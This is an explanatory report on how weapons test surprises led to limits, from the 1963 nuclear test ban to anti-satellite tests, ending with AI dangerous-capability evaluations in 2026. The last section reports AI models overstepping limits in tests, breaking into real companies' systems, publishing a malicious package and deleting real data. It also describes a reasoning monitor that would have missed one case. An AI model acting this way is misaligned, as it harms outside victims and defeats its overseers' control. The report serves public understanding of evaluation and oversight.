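| In the atmosphere | Heavy | Good | Banned |
| Under water | Contaminates the sea | Good | Banned |
| In outer space | Little, and slow to come down | Less developed | Banned |
| Very large, underground | Little if the rock contains it | Fairly good, because the signal is hard to hide | Allowed |
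| Small, underground | Little if the rock contains it | Poor | Allowed |

The two powers left very large underground tests legal, even though they could probably have policed a ban on them with their own instruments. This counts in favour of the fallout account. The treaty's rule against debris crossing borders also makes sense as protection against contamination. But the weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing underground, which could also explain why the negotiators set no upper limit on yield.

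The ban on tests in outer space fits neither account well, since explosions there spread little fallout and were harder to detect than those in the air. A separate wish to keep weapons out of space may partly explain it. In April 1958 Dulles had already suggested that countries use space only for peaceful purposes.

The order of the West's proposals favours the verification account. In July 1962 senior officials considered an atmospheric ban as a "fall-back position" because Moscow strongly opposed inspection. A year later Harriman and Hailsham still asked for a comprehensive ban first. If the West's main aim had been to end fallout, it could have started with the partial ban. The argument over inspectors therefore best explains why the treaty left out underground tests, while fallout helps to explain why a treaty that still allowed them seemed worth having.

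Better evidence of private motives could test that conclusion. In the American documents from 1963, Kennedy's private remarks are mostly about China and national advantage. On 9 July, for example, he told the National Security Council that an atmospheric ban was "to the advantage of the U.S." A record of him accepting a real military disadvantage to end contamination would strengthen the fallout account.

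Minutes of Soviet leadership meetings between April and July 1963 could show whether Khrushchev gave up on a comprehensive ban because of inspectors, contamination or China. According to Burr and Montford's summary of his meeting with Harriman, he regarded a ban in three environments as meeting the demands of world opinion. But his statements to foreign negotiators are weaker evidence than a discussion with his own colleagues would be.

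### Starfish Prime and the treaty

Some accounts list Starfish Prime among the causes of the treaty. The explosion's effect on satellites led the United States to cancel another test, Urraca, but the evidence that it contributed to the treaty is much weaker. Burr and Montford list the concerns behind the American position as world opinion, pressure from allies, the state of the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of nuclear weapons, but do not include damage to satellites. Senior officials discussed a new draft treaty on 24 July 1962, two weeks after the explosion. The editors' summary of that meeting covers detection, inspections and proliferation but not the radiation belt. Kennedy's message to the Senate did not mention the belt either.

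In August 1962, soon after Starfish Prime, the West added outer space to its offer of an atmospheric ban. This is the best argument for a connection, but both sides had proposed limits on space tests before the explosion. When American officials discussed high-altitude tests in 1959 and 1960, they were concerned with how to detect them.

Starfish Prime may still have made the ban on space tests easier to accept, because it showed that a country's nuclear test could disable its own satellites. This is a plausible guess. A NASA or Pentagon paper supporting the space clause on those grounds would make it a documented cause, though of only one part of the treaty.

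### What the surprises supplied

Fallout was probably necessary for the treaty that the three governments signed. If open-air tests had spread no radioactive material, the governments would still have had reasons to want a comprehensive ban and would still have disagreed about inspectors. But a partial ban would have offered them little, since it let weapons development continue underground and McNamara expected it to do less than a comprehensive ban to slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

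Fear of fallout was not enough to bring about the treaty, however, because people also feared fallout when Khrushchev turned down the earlier offers. By July 1963 he had completed a large test programme, come through the missile crisis and split openly with China. The split with China best matches the timing of the treaty, but without Soviet leadership records it is impossible to say how much each event mattered to him.

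The combined effect of many tests mattered more than any single surprise. If Bravo had yielded 6 Mt as expected, the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew might have escaped serious illness, and the international protests might have started later. But other large tests would still have put strontium-90 into milk and children's teeth. Without Starfish Prime, the negotiators would probably have written much the same treaty.

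The fallout surprises did the most to create public demand for limits on testing. Private remarks by Eisenhower and Dulles show that they were aware of this demand, and it helped bring about the 1958 moratorium. Fallout also gave governments a reason to distinguish harmful tests from tolerable ones. Once their laboratories could test underground, governments could meet much of the demand without giving up weapons development. Kimball and Boese write that the treaty unexpectedly eased public pressure for a comprehensive ban, which suggests that many people had objected more to contamination than to the arms race.

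A different surprise helped push the negotiations towards a partial ban. After the weak seismic signals from Nevada in October 1958, the AEC proposed a treaty that left out underground tests. The data did not settle the matter, since the United States kept seeking a comprehensive ban for four more years. Still, the link between this result and the underground exemption is more clearly documented than that of either Bravo or Starfish Prime.

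The decision to sign depended on Khrushchev dropping his objection to a partial ban in the early summer of 1963. The American records link that change to inspections, China and his wish for better relations with the West, and none links it to a particular test result.

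## What did the treaty change, and have other weapons tests led to limits?

The treaty mainly changed where countries tested nuclear weapons. They carried out more tests after it than before. *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, by the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports a ban on all nuclear tests, lists 550 tests up to the end of 1962 and 1,506 since then.

| Period | Tests | Average per year | Atmosphere, space and under water | Underground |
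|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1962 | 550 | 31 | about 460 | about 90 |
| 1963–1996 | 1,496 | 44 | about 70 | about 1,430 |
| 1997–2025 | 10 | fewer than 1 | 0 | 10 |

The tally gives the type of test by country but not by year, so the last two columns are based on the assumption that only France and China tested above ground after 1962. UNSCEAR's *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* has a higher underground total of 1,876 because it counts every device separately. Crews sometimes fired several devices at once, up to eight, which saved money and made the tests harder for distant seismologists to detect.

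Explosions became much smaller, partly because crews wanted to keep the debris in the ground. By UNSCEAR's figures, the average yield was about 810 kt in the atmosphere and 48 kt underground. A few underground tests were still very large, including one of almost 5 Mt that the United States set off under Amchitka Island, Alaska, in November 1971.

The treaty did little to slow weapons development. The United States carried out 300 tests up to 1962 and 730 afterwards, while the Soviet Union carried out 221 up to 1962 and 494 afterwards. The National Security Archive calls the treaty a public health success but says it helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

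### The fall in fallout

By 1979 the average dose from fallout was almost 90 per cent below its 1963 peak. It fell quickly because debris stays in the atmosphere for little more than a year on average. The peak dose in the northern hemisphere, where most of the tests took place, was about twice that in the south.

*Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* puts the total dose from all atmospheric tests, including what future generations will receive, at 3.5 millisieverts per person, about as much as natural sources deliver in a year and a half. The total amount of strontium-90 in the soil peaked around 1970 and had dropped by almost half by 2000. Carbon-14 now gives people a larger dose than all the other fallout in their food.

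The treaty was only part of the reason for the decline. Both superpowers had finished their latest atmospheric series by the end of 1962, so the dose would have started to fall soon anyway. But they had also stopped in 1958, then resumed with the heaviest two years of testing on record. After 1963 neither tested in the atmosphere again, even when relations were at their worst.

### Leaks from underground tests

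Underground explosions sometimes vented radioactive gas or dust through cracks or the shaft. UNSCEAR reports that 32 tests in Nevada contaminated land outside the test site. The treaty banned tests that sent debris across a border and set no minimum amount, so even a harmless trace could count as a violation.

The problem arose within 18 months. On 15 January 1965 a Soviet test near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, vented. Four days later the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1965) announced that American instruments had detected the leak, that it was too small to expose anyone measurably, and that the State Department had asked Moscow for information. The government was careful not to call the leak a violation, but some members of Congress were less cautious. The CIA's *DCI Briefing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1965) records Senator Bourke Hickenlooper saying he was certain the Soviet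 Union had broken the treaty deliberately.

The best-known American leak came from Baneberry, a Nevada test on 18 December 1970. About three and a half minutes after the explosion, a crack opened in the ground and released a radioactive cloud. In an internal memorandum, *Venting from AEC Nuclear Test of December 18, 1970 (BANEBERRY)*, the American arms control official Keeny (1971) lists unusual geology and an unexpectedly high yield as possible causes. Canada reported orally that it had found debris that had probably come from the test, but it made no formal protest and said it did not regard the leak as a violation.

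Baneberry led to only a temporary limit. The AEC suspended testing in Nevada while it investigated, at first until the end of January and then until at least March. This surprising result had a documented effect on policy, but the agency was trying to make underground tests safer so that it could continue them.

By the mid-1970s, complaints about Soviet leaks had become routine. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 12344 From the Department of State* (1975) contains a confidential note about debris from two Soviet tests in 1974 and mentions 17 earlier cases. *Telegram 301860 From the Department of State* (1975), sent that December, adds three more, for a total of 22. Both notes called the leaks "inconsistent with the terms" of the treaty.

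*Telegram 92577 From the Department of State* (1976) contains the Soviet reply. Moscow denied that its tests could have dropped radioactive particles abroad, then said its own monitors had detected radioactive products from two American tests earlier that year. It also described the treaty as banning "radioactive fallout" beyond a country's borders. The English text bans the presence of debris. This is stricter because instruments can detect material in the air that never falls in significant amounts.

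According to the telegram, Washington had deliberately avoided a direct accusation. Both countries' tests had leaked radioactive debris, and both governments wanted more arms control agreements. The Soviet diplomat who delivered the reply said that unfounded claims should not get in the way of such agreements. Publishing the evidence would also have revealed how each country collected it. When the United States publicly accused Moscow of a violation over a test in February 1987, American officials refused to say where they had found the debris or how much there was, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviet N-test attacked* (1987).

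Governments therefore tolerated small breaches of the debris rule to preserve the treaty. This was probably sensible for public health, since the leaks were tiny compared with the fallout from atmospheric tests. But it left people living near the test sites with little protection. In Kazakhstan, leaks from two tests in February 1989 set off a mass protest movement, and the republic's government closed the Semipalatinsk site in August 1991.

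Underground testing also produced at least one surprise. Scientists had expected plutonium to stay where it was in the dry Nevada ground, but thirty years after one test, they found some in a well 1.3 km away. Tiny particles suspended in the groundwater had apparently carried it there.

### France and China

France and China never signed the treaty and continued testing in the atmosphere. France had exploded its first four devices in the Algerian desert, then moved to the Pacific atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa in 1966. Crews hung most of the devices from balloons a few hundred metres up, which reduced local fallout. Only about 5,000 people lived within 1,000 km, but the wind sometimes carried debris towards them. On 17 July 1974 rain brought fallout down on Tahiti, 1,200 km away. *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* estimates that the most exposed people received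 1 to 5 millisieverts in the year after such events.

China carried out 22 atmospheric tests at Lop Nor, in its far west, between 1964 and 1980. From 1968, Chinese tests supplied most of the strontium-90 falling on the northern hemisphere. French tests supplied most of it in the southern hemisphere until 1976. The two countries produced nearly all the new fallout in this period, but the amounts were much smaller than in the early 1960s.

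Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over its atmospheric tests. France announced the following year that it would move its tests underground, and the court then ruled that there was nothing left to decide. China made its last atmospheric test in October 1980. France and China both accepted the same limit as the superpowers without joining the treaty, after they had learned to test underground.

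### Limits on underground tests

The first limit on the size of underground tests came in 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test weapons above 150 kt. Until then, underground testing had continued intensively without any limit on yield, according to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a memoir by a participant in the talks. A second treaty, in 1976, applied the same limit to peaceful explosions.

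The new limit was loose. In 1960 the United States had proposed a threshold that it estimated at about 13 kt. The 1974 threshold was more than ten times as high, and nearly two-thirds of all Soviet tests were below 20 kt. Neither treaty took legal effect until 1990, although both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime.

A comprehensive ban became possible after the Cold War. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, and the United States in September 1992. Negotiations began in 1994, and France and China both stopped testing in 1996 after completing a final series. The resulting Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. President Clinton signed it with the pen Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

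No surprising test result led to this treaty. The rivalry that had driven most of the testing was over, and the main testing powers had already stopped or were about to. Seismology had also improved greatly since the disputes of 1959.

The treaty has not entered into force because all 44 countries on a list of states with nuclear technology must ratify it first. Eight have never done so: the United States, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. The US Senate voted against it in 1999. A ninth country, Russia, ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

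Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested since 1996. The Arms Control Association counts ten tests in all, the last in September 2017. The organisation that will enforce the treaty already runs most of a planned network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. But it cannot send inspectors to investigate a suspicious event until the treaty enters into force.

### Nuclear testing in late 2026

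On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with those of other countries. It was unclear what he meant. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that this department does not test warheads. Warhead testing is the job of the Department of Energy, which already runs many experiments without a nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump was talking about missiles, and later statements by senior officials did not settle the question.

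The threat followed several years of mutual suspicion. *What Europe and Non-Nuclear States Can Do to Reinforce Restraint* (Chevreuil and Horschig, 2025) describes increased activity at the Russian and Chinese test sites and President Putin's promise in February 2023 to test if the United States did. Each country has a reason to prepare in case another tests first, and the others then treat those preparations as evidence of an imminent test.

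Early in 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear test at Lop Nor in June 2020. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that China and Russia both deny testing. In his speech *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said that records from the treaty's monitoring network and from civilian seismologists are inconclusive. He said the network may be unable to tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one or an earthquake at such low yields.

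The argument resembles the one over the Nevada data in 1959, when American officials worried that the Soviet Union could hide tests from a proposed monitoring network. American officials now allege that China has hidden a test from a much better network. Decoupling, the method of muffling an explosion in a large cavity, is also an issue again. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the US agency that maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026) said the experiment would help it detect low-yield nuclear explosions. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes it as an imitation of the kind of test China has allegedly carried out.

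The United States seems to have little technical reason to resume explosive tests. In *Major Powers Stopped Nuclear Tests in 1998*, Kwong (2024) quotes no one who wanted them at the Nevada site. The official in charge of the American stockpile told her group that he could not imagine a technical problem that testing would solve best. Chevreuil and Horschig think China would gain the most from a general return to testing, because it has tested far less than the other two powers and has less data.

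No country had openly resumed testing by October 2026. That month Atwood and Winkie reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) that the two governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. In November about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an on-site inspection in Namibia. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation, said in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) that one team played the inspectors and another played the country under suspicion.

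### The sheep at Dugway

Tests of other weapons have also harmed people or property far away, and in two cases governments set limits afterward. Both cases can be checked in the same way as the nuclear surprises, by looking for a prediction, a result outside it, and documents linking that result to the decision to set limits.

On 13 March 1968, a jet sprayed VX, a nerve agent, over a target at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in the Utah desert. One of its tanks malfunctioned and kept releasing the agent as the jet climbed. The wind carried some of the VX to Skull Valley, nearly 30 miles away, where it settled on snow and grass. Over the next few days, thousands of sheep fell ill or died. Counts reach about 6,000, including sheep that veterinarians put down.

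The Army knew how poisonous VX was, but expected it to land inside the test site. As with Castle Bravo, the planners were wrong about where the harm would fall, and ranchers bore most of it. Nobody died, but the accident showed that a slightly different wind might have carried the agent towards people. The Army first denied responsibility, then paid the main owner about $377,000 without formally admitting fault.

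The accident's clearest effect was on testing. Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, cited it in a campaign against secret work on chemical and biological weapons, and Congress held hearings in 1969. That November, Congress passed a law restricting the transport and open-air testing of lethal agents. The law required officials to show that a test was necessary for national security and to have its health risks reviewed. The Army stopped testing lethal nerve agents in the open air that year.

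On 25 November 1969 President Nixon went much further and gave up biological weapons altogether. He ordered the American stockpile destroyed and limited research to defence. International negotiations then led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned developing or possessing such weapons.

Dugway helps explain why Nixon's government was reviewing chemical and biological weapons, but it does little to explain his decision. VX is a chemical weapon, and he kept those, promising only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating ones. His advisers thought biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that the country did not need them because it had nuclear weapons. They also worried about showing poorer countries that germs could be a cheap alternative to a nuclear bomb. American use of tear gas and herbicides in the Vietnam War had already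 made the subject controversial.

The accident therefore meets all three parts of the check for the restrictions on open-air testing, but it was at most one of several causes of the ban on biological weapons. The 1972 convention that established that ban had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining it. No treaty banned the possession of chemical weapons until 1993.

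### Anti-satellite tests

On 11 January 2007 China destroyed one of its own old weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, with a missile. The collision produced more debris than any other event in the history of spaceflight. Three other countries have destroyed satellites with missiles.

| Test | Approximate altitude | Pieces large enough to track |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1985 | 530 km | about 285 |
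| China, 2007 | 860 km | more than 3,000 |
| United States, 2008 | 250 km | about 175 |
| India, 2019 | 280 km | about 130 |
| Russia, 2021 | 480 km | more than 1,500 |

Altitude matters because thin air gradually slows the fragments until they fall and burn up. Most fragments at 250 km fall within weeks, but many at 860 km will stay in orbit for decades. Even a fragment a centimetre across can wreck a satellite, and there are far more fragments of that size than pieces radar can track.

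Space agencies could have predicted the harm from the Chinese test. The American test of 1985 had left debris in orbit for well over a decade, and in 2002 the main space agencies, including China's, had agreed on guidelines against deliberately creating long-lived debris. There is no public record of what the Chinese planners expected. They may have underestimated the number of fragments or accepted the risk.

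The Russian test was even less surprising because it came after the Chinese one. On 15 November 2021 Russia destroyed Cosmos 1408, a defunct Soviet satellite. The seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, had to shelter in their spacecraft as the station passed near the debris. Russia's defence ministry said the fragments posed no danger.

In both cases the tests harmed everyone who used nearby orbits, including the countries that had carried them out. Radiation from the 1962 Starfish Prime test had similarly disabled American and British satellites.

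The two tests led to very different reactions, even though the Chinese one was much worse. After the Chinese test in 2007, several governments protested, and the United Nations endorsed voluntary guidelines on debris that were already in preparation. A year later the United States shot down one of its own satellites, saying it wanted to stop a tank of toxic fuel from reaching the ground. On 18 April 2022, five months after the Russian test, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced a US moratorium on destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, the sea or the air.

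Harris cited both the Russian and the Chinese tests, so the link between the harm and the decision is well documented. Other developments probably contributed to the decision. The number of working satellites had risen from under a thousand in 2007 to more than four thousand, and many of the new ones were American. The United States also wanted a proposal to take to the UN talks on threats in space that opened in Geneva three weeks later.

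In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution calling on all countries to make the same commitment. Of the four countries that had destroyed a satellite, only the United States voted in favour. China and Russia voted against it, and India abstained.

The American pledge rules out a harmful way of testing anti-satellite missiles but not the missiles themselves. A country that follows it can keep its missiles, fire them at an empty point in space, and develop lasers, jammers or satellites that attack other satellites. China and Russia objected to these gaps, and have long proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space instead. The United States considers their draft impossible to verify and notes that it would not ban missiles launched from the ground. The United States also gave up little by making the pledge, since it had already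 shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite.

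## What have tests of dangerous AI capabilities found, and how have governments responded?

AI developers usually run dangerous-capability evaluations before they release a model, because they cannot be sure in advance what it will be able to do. Nuclear laboratories designed their test devices to explode, whereas a general-purpose AI model that is good at writing software may also turn out to be good at breaking into it, whether or not its developers wanted that. The best-known evaluation results of 2026 concerned computer security.

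### How an evaluation works

To decide which abilities to look for, testers begin with a threat scenario, which describes who might do harm and how. For example, a criminal group with modest skills might use a model to break into a hospital's network. The group would need to find a vulnerability (a flaw in the network's software), write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), and then move from one computer to the next.

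Testers cannot attack a real hospital, so they use tasks that stand in for the attack. A common one is the capture-the-flag challenge. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in a September 2026 assessment that the model gets a fictional scenario and must retrieve a secret piece of information, the "flag", from a target machine. Longer exercises simulate an attack with many steps. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked these abilities since 2023 and has had to keep building harder tests, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Once every new model passes a test, testers can no longer use it to measure how much the latest one has improved.

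Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, because a determined attacker would do the same. They give it software tools, plenty of time and repeated attempts, and they usually switch off the safeguards that would make the released version refuse. Repetition matters a great deal. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts will fail most single trials, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts is

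1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 per cent

If a model fails at a task in a test, that is weak evidence that it is safe, because someone may later find a better way to use it. Success is better evidence of ability, although a practice target may be easier to attack than a real network with people defending it.

Developers compare the test results with thresholds in their safety frameworks, documents in which companies list the abilities that would worry them and what they would do about them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has two thresholds, "high" and "critical". In the 2025 version of its framework, one way for a model to count as critical for cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Companies mostly describe thresholds in words, so someone has to judge whether a model's scores mean it has crossed one.

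Companies usually promise to respond by adding safeguards, tightening security or limiting who can use the model. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. It still planned a broad release, but would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

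### Testing for biological risks

Cyber tasks are fairly easy to score because the model either finds the flag or does not, and testers can repeat the tasks thousands of times. In biology, testers cannot ask anyone to make a dangerous pathogen, so they often run uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a harmless substitute task. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the model or only ordinary sources such as the internet. The task might be writing a plan that experts grade, or doing laboratory work with a safe organism.

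These studies are slow, and small ones give imprecise answers. Suppose 50 people work with a model and 50 without it, and that 30 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second succeed. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.086

or 8.6 percentage points. The measured uplift is 10 points, but the 95 per cent range runs from about −7 to 27, so the model might have helped a lot or not at all. OpenAI ran into this problem in a trial it published in January 2024. Fifty biology experts and fifty students took part, and those with the model scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

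Even a clear test result would not show whether someone could carry out a well-written plan in a laboratory. Companies have therefore sometimes acted without proof that a model was dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had passed the company's threshold for helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

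### Who runs the tests and who sees the results

The companies run most of the tests themselves, sometimes in environments that contractors built. AISI tests some models for the British government. METR, a non-profit evaluator, also tests models, with whatever access the developer agrees to give it.

The public mostly sees what a company decides to publish, typically in a "system card" that comes out with the model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview covers the tests called for by the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's separate risk report leaves out passages that might help people misuse the model or that reveal commercial secrets. An internal team whose job is to challenge the company's conclusions received the missing text.

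A developer therefore judges its own product, much as the Atomic Energy Commission judged its own tests, but the developer's incentives are more mixed. An alarming result may bring regulation, but it also advertises the model's capabilities. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies so they could secure their own software first. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards to control the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI was also finishing a similar model for a small group of companies.

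The model could find complex vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's testers were most concerned that it could turn them into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete attack. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) give this as one of the main reasons for the model's restricted release.

Outside testers agreed that the model was an advance. AISI found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. But the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

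Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Its ability was about seven months ahead of the trend, which would have reached the same level around November.

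Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find vulnerabilities. Companies in Project Glasswing reported many more flaws than before, but they were also spending much more on looking for them, so it was hard to tell how much the model had contributed.

The link between result and decision is well documented by the standard applied to the nuclear tests, since Anthropic's own staff describe it. The evidence of an earlier prediction is weaker. Epoch AI's review came two months after the announcement, so its trend line shows what forecasters could have expected, not what any of them had put on record. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models already had sophisticated hacking skills in 2025 and that Claude Opus 4.6 made a notable jump in February 2026.

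What a forecaster already knew also affected how surprising the result was. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* argues that the model fit the existing trend after allowing for its larger size and the time since earlier models. He thinks the real break was the renewed ability to build larger models. He still supported the restricted release, because a model can reach a dangerous level while improving at the expected rate.

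Anthropic itself chose to restrict its product, and the restriction delayed wider access to this class of model for only a limited time. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Governments mostly responded with warnings. American regulators called the heads of large banks to a meeting about Mythos Preview, according to Adaptive Security, a company that sells security training. In June the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems might be months away rather than years, according to a joint statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The agencies told company boards to check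 that their defences would work in a real incident, but they did not name any AI company or ask any to stop anything.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI had not intended this and later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner.

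On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In all three, the models were working on capture-the-flag challenges built by Irregular, an outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, also from Irregular's tests.

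| Model | Runs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
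| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task |

The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Events this rare are easy to miss. The fourth incident took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, in records its first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found nothing else as serious.

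Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during AISI's own testing. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

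Anthropic's planners wrongly assumed that the test environment was closed and that the models would not behave so badly if it wasn't. Their checks before release had not revealed this behavior. As with Castle Bravo, the planners' mistakes harmed people who had no part in the test.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in its September assessment. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier steps were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

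The company concluded that its models had been reckless in pursuing their task and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also stressed that it had not found the models pursuing goals of their own, working with other copies or trying to hide what they had done.

Anthropic built a simulated version of the task to see whether newer models had the same fault. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of trials. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated. They were right this time, so the company was cautious about applying the results to the real world.

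The filters on Anthropic's public models would have blocked the first three incidents, but testers had switched them off to measure the models' full ability. One newer type of monitor, which looks for signs of sabotage in a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated.

Anthropic notified the organisations that its models had broken into, tightened its requirements for test partners and agreed to let METR investigate independently for at least eight weeks. It also added tests for this behaviour and repeated its support for a coordinated and verifiable way to control the pace of AI development. The incidents led Anthropic to change how it tested models, as Bravo had led the task force to enlarge the danger area, but Anthropic did not stop testing them.

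### The European Commission's inquiries

The strongest official response to the break-ins came from the European Union. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on a Euronews report, reports that by mid-October the Commission's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they tested and contained their models. Some lawyers doubt that the law applies, because it exempts certain research and the models were being tested when they broke into the outside systems. If they are right, the exemption would cover the stage at which developers run models without their usual safeguards.

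*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers and might open formal investigations before the end of the month. The inquiries are clearly connected to the incidents, but the Commission had not yet imposed any limit or fine.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

Encryption protects data such as bank logins and private messages by relying on mathematical problems too hard for an attacker to solve. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve some of the problems in use today. Standards bodies have therefore approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that rely on different mathematics. Many organisations planned to take several years to switch.

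On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they had always been there. They do not affect the post-quantum standards approved by NIST, the American standards agency, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

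Cryptographers trust an algorithm when many experts have tried to break it and failed. Their trust is a rough prediction that it will survive further attempts. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave some warning that AI might change this. It reported two new attacks found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, but the December findings did.

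The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects classified American systems, published its advice on 2 December, three days before the companies' statement. NSA (2026) urged the operators of those systems to "immediately accelerate" the change to post-quantum cryptography. It told them to list every place where they used vulnerable methods and to prioritize equipment that would be hard to update later. The NSA and two other agencies also said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

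Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that it was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre kept its timetable, under which the most important systems should switch by the end of 2030. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, but he said the deadlines were not optional.

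Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch, which had been several years away, up to the first half of 2027. They also restricted access to the findings and began strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's call for a faster change, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

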